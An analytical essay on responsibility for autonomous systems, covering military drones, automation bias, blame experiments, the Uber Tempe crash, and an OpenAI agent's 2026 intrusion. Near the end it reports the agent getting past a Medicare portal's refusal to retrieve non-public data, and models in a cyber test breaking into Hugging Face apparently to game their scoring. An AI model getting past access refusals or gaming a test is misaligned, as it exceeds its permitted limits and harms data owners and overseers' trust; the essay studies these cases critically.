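Armies can also keep more human control over a weapon than it technically needs. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator still has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. That puts the drone at level 3 in use, regardless of the level it could reach.

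### A rocket shield and a radar hunter

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense system, tracks its users' reasons fairly well, since it fires at rockets that threaten the area they want to protect. Its actions also trace back to the officers who chose the area and understand what the system does there. The operator's split-second veto adds little control, so most of it comes from decisions people made earlier.

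Amoroso and Tamburrini consider Iron Dome less troubling than most autonomous weapons because its targets are objects, and they note that no state has challenged its autonomy in international talks. But defensive systems can still kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries fired even though their users had an overwhelming reason not to.

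Israel's Harpy NG is an offensive drone that can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy. Operators don't have to do anything after activating it. If a bus full of refugees parked beside a radar in the seventh hour, the commander would have a strong reason to call off the attack. The drone probably wouldn't respond to that reason, because it looks for radar signals and has little ability to tell what else is there. Harpy NG therefore fails to meet the tracking condition over a town, though it might meet it over an empty desert. It could meet the tracing condition in both places if the officer who launched it knew its limits. That knowledge would make her more to blame for launching it over the town.

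Amoroso and Tamburrini's model also treats the two weapons differently. Harpy NG operates at level 5 for hours in places where circumstances can change, so the model would presumably require a person to choose or approve each target. Iron Dome operates at about level 4, and there is a strong case for an exception because requiring approval for every interception would let rockets through. Taken literally, though, the model allows that exception only after states have agreed to it. This seems too strict for a rocket defense system, since the people it protects would be less safe until states reached an agreement.

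### Control in name only

A person may have authority over a decision but no real influence on it. The simplest cause is lack of time. If software proposes 120 targets an hour to one officer, she has thirty seconds for each, including the time to read the screen.

The hospital porter lacked information, so more time wouldn't have helped. A better screen would have marked the urgent drawer and shown the time by which the patient needed its contents.

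People with enough time and information may still trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

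| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and grading an image is unlike approving an attack. In an experiment closer to military work, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a security context. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. A short training course could therefore make an operator worse at supervising a machine.

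Suppose targeting software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 proposals, and an officer has to approve each one. If she corrects wrong proposals about as often as the inexperienced radiologists did, she stops about 10 bad attacks and approves about 40. Her review helps, but an army would be exaggerating if it described every attack as a human decision.

The hospital can't tell from an approval rate alone whether a pharmacist is checking the cart's proposed routes. If she accepts all 200, she may have checked them carefully and found nothing wrong, or she may have pressed the button without looking. The hospital could find out by slipping 20 bad routes into a training session. If she caught only three, it should give her more time or a clearer screen, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

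The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. NDTV reported that the same doctrine suggests the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The value of that assurance depends on how much time and information the human has, and on how often the human disagrees with the machine's output when it's wrong.

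### What the American rule requires

The US Department of Defense requires that fully and partly autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. People who authorize or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions.

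The rule doesn't require a person to approve each target. Just Security notes that operators need not be in constant control, so a commander could exercise her judgment when she launches the weapon and not control it afterward. The rule doesn't ban any type of weapon either. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy when the department reissued the directive in 2023, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it.

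The US told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment changes with the circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini would agree that it changes. But under their model, a high level of human control is the default and states must justify each exception to one another, whereas the American rule sets no default and leaves the choice to the department.

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The commander judged an attack on a formation, and she might have judged it differently if she had known that one of the tanks would be parked beside a school.

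The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive in June, also requires the new text to respect the military chain of command. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether a new text exists. The department is preparing to use many more of these machines. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

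Congress may make the rule more specific. A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list what a weapon needs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says these requirements include ways for people to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, enough data to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The requirements would help with two of the problems above, since monitoring data would inform supervisors and target records would help investigators determine who is responsible for an attack. However, the list does not guarantee operators enough time to think, and the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

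### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have tried to keep some decisions for people by restricting how customers may use their products. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, Just Security reports. Anthropic refused to allow that use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough for it. That objection wouldn't apply to a sufficiently reliable model.

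A US appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that appeared beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) at the start of October.

The June memorandum applies beyond this one company. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant temporary exceptions. A government has good reason to stop a supplier from switching off its equipment during a battle. But the phrase "prevent use of" also seems broad enough to cover some cases where a company declines in advance to supply a product for one purpose, which is a different matter.

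### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, the convention's members endorsed non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the consensus goes no further, because even states that want meaningful human control disagree about what it involves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

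The convention's Review Conference ended early on November 21, 2026, without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on one, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

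The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". She also said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

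The result is modest, but after more than ten years of discussing whether to draft an instrument, the members have agreed for the first time to do so. It is hard to see how Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would work under the same consensus rule. If all states had to agree to every exception, a hostile government could block one for a neighbor's rocket defenses.

The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, ban those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons rests on accuracy and answerability, and engineers might avoid it by building weapons whose effects commanders can predict. The ban on targeting people would apply however well the weapon performed, so its supporters need the dignity argument unless they believe that machines will never be able to tell a fighter from a civilian. Iron Dome would probably fall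 under neither ban. Harpy NG targets radars rather than people, so its legality would depend on whether its commanders could predict what else it would hit.

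## How the word autonomous shifts blame

Most people who hear about a robot accident decide whom to blame without working through the six questions. They may have only a headline or a company's statement to go on, and the word "autonomous" can change their decision. Psychologists usually test this by describing an accident to people and varying how independent the machine seems.

### Two early experiments

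*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) reports one of the first experiments on how a robot's autonomy affects blame, inspired by a study of a hospital delivery robot. Kim and Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behavior. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but blamed the robot just as much. If hospital staff react the same way, a pharmacist may feel less responsible for late medicine as the cart does more by itself, even if she caused the delay by loading the wrong drawer.

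Furlough, Stokes and Gillan gave 164 people 18 imaginary scenarios involving errors by robots at work, according to Inverse. In some, a person operated the robot, and in others, the robot was autonomous and the person only monitored it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports that participants blamed the non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, and the autonomous one almost as much as the human. A press release from NC State made the stronger claim that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. In the same release, Gillan asked whether employers would want robots that could take the blame for errors, since such robots might make it harder to hold employees accountable.

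These scenarios changed the person's job as well as the robot. Somebody who only monitors a robot usually has less control than somebody who operates it, so it can be reasonable to blame her less. To find out how the word "autonomous" itself affects blame, researchers have to keep everything else the same.

### Changing only the label

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) varied how a machine was described in 24 short accident stories. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod impales his shoulder. Half the time, participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and half the time that "a fabrication machine" was. Each of the 145 participants read eight stories and rated the machine's blameworthiness and its agency, meaning mental abilities such as self-control. They also rated a manager described as directly responsible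 for safety.

The label raised blame for the machine by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also attributed more agency to it, which statistically accounted for part of the extra blame. Blame for the manager hardly changed and, given the margin of error, is unlikely to have fallen by more than about a tenth of a point.

A repeat with 143 people found a similar rise of 0.35 points. Participants rated both robots and machines as having almost no feelings, so they were willing to blame something they didn't think could suffer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes a related finding by Minjoo Joo that people blamed AI systems more if they thought the systems had humanlike minds.

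In their last experiment, Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about a raid in which a military robot fires its machine gun and a civilian girl later dies. Some read that the robot had advanced sensors and little human oversight, while others read about a simpler robot under closer supervision. Participants blamed the advanced robot more than the simpler one, but they blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator about as much in one version as in the other, and much more than either robot.

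### Changing what the person does

People can be blamed much less when a scenario gives them a smaller role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults about a legal decision that went wrong because mitigating information had received too little weight. In one version, the AI only searched and organized documents. In another, it recommended a decision that a human reviewer could examine and reject. In the last, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

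The table compares these results with Dawtry and Callan's. All the ratings use scales from 1 to 7, but Liu and Li's measure combined blame with related judgments such as legal responsibility.

| What changed in the story | Machine's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" (Dawtry and Callan) | +0.29 | Manager +0.03 |
| Advanced military robot instead of a simpler one (Dawtry and Callan) | +0.58 | Officer −0.01, operator −0.17 |
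| AI recommends a decision instead of finding documents (Liu and Li) | +1.23 | Reviewer −1.12 |
| AI does most of the analysis instead of finding documents (Liu and Li) | +2.77 | Reviewer −1.69 |

None of the changes for the manager, officer or operator was statistically significant. The word alone seems to make people blame the machine slightly more, and they seem to excuse a person mainly when they think she had less control. However, Dawtry and Callan may have kept the manager's rating from falling by stating that safety was his job. Liu and Li changed the AI's abilities and the reviewer's authority together, and they couldn't establish why 18 of the original 318 records were left out, so their figures also need caution. Their participants rated only the reviewer and the AI, so they couldn't blame the officials who had given the reviewer such a limited task.

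When people have others to blame, they sometimes shift blame to them. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that participants blamed drivers more than users of self-driving cars, and shifted blame to others as the human became less involved. Dawtry and Callan review earlier research which found that a car's autonomy increased the blame placed on its manufacturer.

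In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each act independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the last study, more blame for one meant less for the other. People seem to divide blame as they would compensation, although blame has no fixed total.

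Blame also depends on who chooses the means. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one agent told another to make money, and the other decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the agent who gave the order, whether the hacker was the human or the AI. Köhler would say that an AI's choice of means doesn't excuse the person who set the aim. The participants didn't necessarily disagree, since they could blame the hacker more and still blame the person who gave the order.

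### What the experiments can't settle

These experiments measure whom people blame. That is poor evidence of who deserves blame; players blamed the robot Robovie, for example. The results are more useful for predicting how juries, customers or the cart's users will react.

It's also unclear what participants take "autonomous" to mean. One reader told that an autonomous robot injured a worker may sensibly infer only that nobody was steering it, which is task autonomy. Another may imagine that the robot had purposes of its own. Dawtry and Callan's questions don't fully distinguish these interpretations, since one of their agency items was whether the machine "can influence the outcome of situations", which is true of any factory robot. Their first two experiments also averaged ratings of blame with ratings of whether the machine caused the accident, even though a machine can cause an accident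 without being to blame.

A better test would compare how much people blame "an autonomous robot" with how much they blame "a robot that works without an operator, for a purpose its owner chose". If people blamed the robot less when given the longer description, some readers of the shorter one probably took "autonomous" to mean more than working without an operator.

The findings are also mixed. *Who is responsible?* mentions a study in which people held partners with *less* apparent agency more responsible, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot.

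### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in one crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

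Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected its own readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

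Elish accepts that the operators and pilots contributed to these accidents. The pilots had enough time to recover from the stall and should have known how, so they may deserve some blame. She argues that blaming only them leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who also had control, often with more time to think.

Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicized accident, when an operator is easy to find and the software's designers are not. She doesn't expect one after every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses while the technicians' screens showed that no dose had been delivered. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already identified the fault.

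Some experiments support the idea. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 people blamed the human driver more than the car when both made mistakes. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a study in which most participants held the driver responsible without considering how automation makes it harder to take over. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as constrained by its programming and therefore expect its human teammate to question and overrule it. If so, making a machine seem less autonomous could move the blame to the nearest person. But the evidence is mixed, and in another driving study people blamed automated drivers more.

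People who blame an AI may later shift some of that blame to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36 percent gave the AI some of it. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, with the percentage depending on how the researchers calculated it.

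How often this happens is very uncertain, but it can reduce or eliminate a victim's compensation. If a victim has lost $100,000 and jurors put her 10 percent at fault, she would recover $90,000 under most of the milder American rules and nothing under the strictest. People therefore need to be told both that a machine can't be to blame and what each person could control and foresee.

### Whether engineers should keep the word

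Funk and Coeckelbergh argue that people developed words like "autonomy" and "responsibility" for human beings, and that using them for technical functions implicitly gives machines human values. Dawtry and Callan's results are consistent with this argument. Calling a machine an "autonomous robot" in an otherwise identical story made people credit it with more self-control.

Funk and Coeckelbergh keep the word. They sort tools into six forms, from hand axes to an imaginary machine with full autonomy, and place today's social robots just below the top, in the categories "embedded technical autonomy" and "technical semi-autonomy". A semi-autonomous robot sets some aims while people monitor it. For example, it might detect that its user keeps forgetting his door key and start playing memory games with him. They describe this as finding its "own aims", although somebody else gave it the purpose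 of helping its user, so even careful writers can make a technical description sound like personal autonomy.

An engineer could reply that the technical usage is well established and does no harm once it is defined. Physicists say that a falling weight does work, and nobody confuses this with human labor. Elish herself calls machines "autonomous" after explaining in a footnote that she means a matter of degree. The experiments don't refute this reply, because Dawtry and Callan didn't define the word for their participants.

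The reply works for a technical standard, whose readers can look up the term. It is weaker for a press release, because the word usually appears without its definition and readers of an accident story are already wondering whom to blame. "The cart works without an operator" is just as short and much harder to misread.

### Spotting the two errors

Readers can check whether a company's statement mentions any people. "The autonomous cart chose to visit that ward last" overstates the cart's independence by leaving out the maker who wrote the rule about travel time and the manager who left the urgent setting off. "Staff can stop the cart at any time" overstates the staff's control, because the porter's screen never showed the urgent dose. Readers can also compare the statement with the company's earlier advertising. In 2015, Elon Musk said of Tesla's Autosteer, "It's almost to the point where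 you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. A company may benefit from both errors if it praises a machine's independence before a crash and stresses the driver's authority afterward.

An accident report deserves suspicion if it blames the software's choice without identifying who set the software's aim and tested it. A report that says an operator "failed to intervene" should also say what she could see, how long she had to act and whether a typical operator would have succeeded. "The system performed as designed" doesn't clear the designers, since the design may be at fault. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Under that standard, a badly planned handover looks like the pilot's failure.

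The date of a news story matters because early reports often name an operator before anyone has examined the software. Other causes may also appear only at the end of a story. An Associated Press story on Three Mile Island began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only in its closing lines that the plant's design made it especially hard to control. Headlines that blame a machine can be incomplete too. The *New York Times* attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", which correctly identified the cause but not the company that had sold the software.

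These signs are reasons to look further, but sometimes the simple story is true. For example, a report that blamed the hospital's technician for ignoring complaints would be right.

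## A fatal test drive and an AI agent's intrusion, judged step by step

Real cases are harder to judge than the hospital's late antibiotic, because records are incomplete and the people involved have reasons to describe events in their own favor. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites. Both systems were working without step-by-step human help, and people disagreed about whom to blame for each incident.

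### The last six seconds in Tempe

At about ten at night on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from the nearest crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber had installed its experimental driving software in the car, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes while an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The table shows the sequence of events according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

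| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
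| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Predicted a collision and held off braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

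When someone has walked steadily across a road for five seconds, her next step is easy to predict from her path so far. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's path every time it reclassified her, and based its next prediction on what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

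Uber had also restricted the car's braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency. After that, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. If a collision was unavoidable, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

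The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had delegated steering, speed and obstacle detection to the car on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. Calling the car "self-driving" obscures the fact that Uber left emergencies mainly to the operator.

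The car was causally but not morally responsible for Herzberg's death. Uber drew its route and Uber's engineers wrote its preference for smooth driving, so it had no aims of its own. It also couldn't answer for her death, since it didn't even represent her as a person.

### Excuses for the operator and for Uber

The operator's job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. During the roughly half hour the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

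The operator had enough control to prevent the crash. The car was 243 feet from Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who noticed her then and took a second and a half to react could have stopped in roughly 170 feet, assuming the braking that the police thought possible on that road. Even an attentive driver might have noticed her later in the dark, but slowing down would also have given Herzberg more time to cross. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator also knew what her job required, since she had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times.

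She has a partial excuse. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of it. That would be a good excuse if her mind had wandered after an hour of uneventful driving, but it is a poor one for streaming a show.

Complacency counts more heavily against Uber, which had designed a job that people predictably do badly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The unit that ran the tests had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

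Uber could have foreseen that its car would eventually meet someone crossing away from a crosswalk, even without predicting Herzberg in particular. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the stretch of road where she died had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, but people do cross roads away from crosswalks. When the city counted pedestrians there after the crash, it found 66 in a day along about 500 feet of road with no sidewalk, although a concert nearby had probably raised the number. A brick pattern on the median also looked like a footpath, despite signs telling people not to cross.

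Uber turned off Volvo's braking system because, according to both companies, the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. That doesn't explain why Uber put the car on public roads without an equivalent system. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune reported.

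Uber also cannot use Matthias's argument that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Its engineers might not have been able to predict each wrong label, but they wrote the rules that made those labels so dangerous.

### How the blame divides

The operator deserves serious blame because she could have prevented the death that night by watching the road. So do the people who ran Uber's tests, who could have prevented it in several ways months earlier. Arizona's transportation department deserves some blame too, because it barely supervised such tests. Herzberg broke the law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thought drugs might have affected her judgment. She helped cause the crash, but that doesn't reduce what a company owes pedestrians when it tests a car among them.

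The NTSB's report is compatible with this division of blame, because its findings are about causal responsibility and the board expressly does not assign fault or blame. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors, but somebody who contributed less directly to a death can still be more to blame for it.

The last question is which decision should have stayed with a person. The decisions that most needed human judgment came before the emergency, such as whether the software was ready for public roads at night and whether one operator was enough. Uber also left emergency braking to the operator, when the machine should have shared it because people are often too slow, as they are at intercepting rockets. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and nobody can hear a warning, understand it and brake in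 that time.

### What the prosecutors decided

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a possible conflict of interest. In 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

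The operator's conviction matches the moral verdict fairly well. Her sentence was mild for a case in which someone died, but that seems right because her employer had made her failure so likely.

The decision not to prosecute Uber fits this assessment only if nobody takes it to mean that the company did nothing wrong. A prosecutor has to prove a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt. Uber's failures consisted of many decisions by different people, and perhaps none of them was a crime. Polk could therefore be right about the law even if several managers deserve at least as much blame as the operator. The result looks like a moral crumple zone, since a court convicted only the person closest to the machine. But she had much more power to prevent this death than the operators at Three Mile Island had to prevent the meltdown.

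The verdict on her would change if she had been attending to the tablet that Uber had mounted in the car for operators to log unusual events. She told investigators that she was doing this just before the crash, but the tablet's data didn't support her account. She hadn't used the tablet in the last 19 minutes, and it had shown nothing that needed her input.

Suppose the data had confirmed that she spent those five seconds logging an event, as Uber had instructed. She would have a good excuse, and nearly all the blame would fall on Uber for giving a lone operator a second task that took her eyes off the road. A little might remain with her, because Uber told operators to log events only when it was safe. The car would have done exactly the same things, so this change in the verdict has nothing to do with its autonomy.

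### A refusal from the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the Australian government gave to parliament in November. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

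The portal blocked the agent's request, but at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, the agent got past the block and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal holds totals rather than individual patients' records, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August, and its security team had recorded it internally by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after that record. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff first saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

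On the first question, people at OpenAI delegated a research topic, and the agent decided on its own where to look and what to do when a website denied it access. The company took weeks to find out what the agent had done, so no one there was supervising it closely enough to stop it.

### Whether exceeding a task shows an aim

The Australian government called it "a rogue AI agent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). "Rogue" suggests that the agent had abandoned its orders and was pursuing something else, which would make the answer to the second question surprising.

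However, an agent can exceed its task while still pursuing the aim somebody gave it. Suppose a newspaper sends a reporter to find out what a hospital spends on drugs. The records office is locked, so she climbs in through a window and copies the accounts. She has exceeded her editor's authorization, but nobody would conclude that she wanted anything other than the figures. Similarly, the AI agent needed data on medical spending and broke into a place that had such data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "attempted to look up answers", a description that also fits a delegated aim pursued past its limits.

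The way OpenAI trained the agent could explain why it didn't stop. If training rewards only correct answers, an agent scores higher by getting past a refusal than by giving up. The hospital cart had a similar problem when it learned to decline trips to the maternity ward. In both cases, people gave the machine a goal that left out something they cared about.

An incident in July 2026 raises the same question. Several models that OpenAI was testing for their maximum ability in cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

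Investigators could learn more about the Medicare agent's aims by rerunning it on a sealed copy of the portal under different conditions. The most useful change would be to give it the spending figures at the start. If it enters the non-public files in 60 of 200 runs without the figures but in only two of 200 with them, the delegated aim explains nearly all the intrusions. If it still enters the files in 58 of 200 runs with the figures, something other than the delegated aim is causing the intrusions.

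They could also change the topic. If the agent is asked about rainfall and tries to get past refusals on weather sites, it is still pursuing whatever people ask it to find. It would be more worrying if it kept returning to the Medicare portal. Another test is to tell the agent that any run in which it gets past a refusal will score zero. If it gave up its score to get into the files, that would be strong evidence that it was not just trying to score well.

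The original logs matter too, although they are easy to misread. The agent may have opened a file with no spending figures in it as a step toward finding them, even if this might look like curiosity. The agent's notes from while it was working are better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, but even those notes may not show what caused its behavior.

Even if the researchers found that the agent had some other aim, that aim might not be its own. Training might have given the agent a general tendency to gain access to systems because this had worked in earlier runs. That tendency would not belong to the person who set the task, and on Hakli and Mäkelä's view it would not belong to the agent either if the agent had no way to reconsider it. The researchers would still have to test whether the agent could give up the tendency for a good reason.

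On the public evidence, the agent was probably pursuing the aim OpenAI had given it.

### Whether the agent could answer for the intrusion

This question is harder to answer for the agent than for the car. A language model can usually write a sensible paragraph on why it is wrong to enter a system that has refused access, whereas Uber's software could not represent that idea. But writing the paragraph doesn't show that the model can act on the reason it describes. The agent continued after it was refused access, although the refusal should have stopped it.

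One failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability, since people who understand that trespassing is wrong sometimes trespass. Better evidence would come from runs in which breaking in would raise the agent's score and nobody seemed to be watching. If the agent regularly stopped in such runs because the files were private, and continued once it learned that their owner had given permission, it would at least be responding to a moral reason, though it might still not understand how an intrusion affects people. Without at least this evidence, there is no good case for blaming the agent, so only people are left as candidates for blame.

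### OpenAI's excuse and the October hearing

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That is probably true, but whether it excuses the company depends on whether people there could have foreseen and prevented the intrusion.

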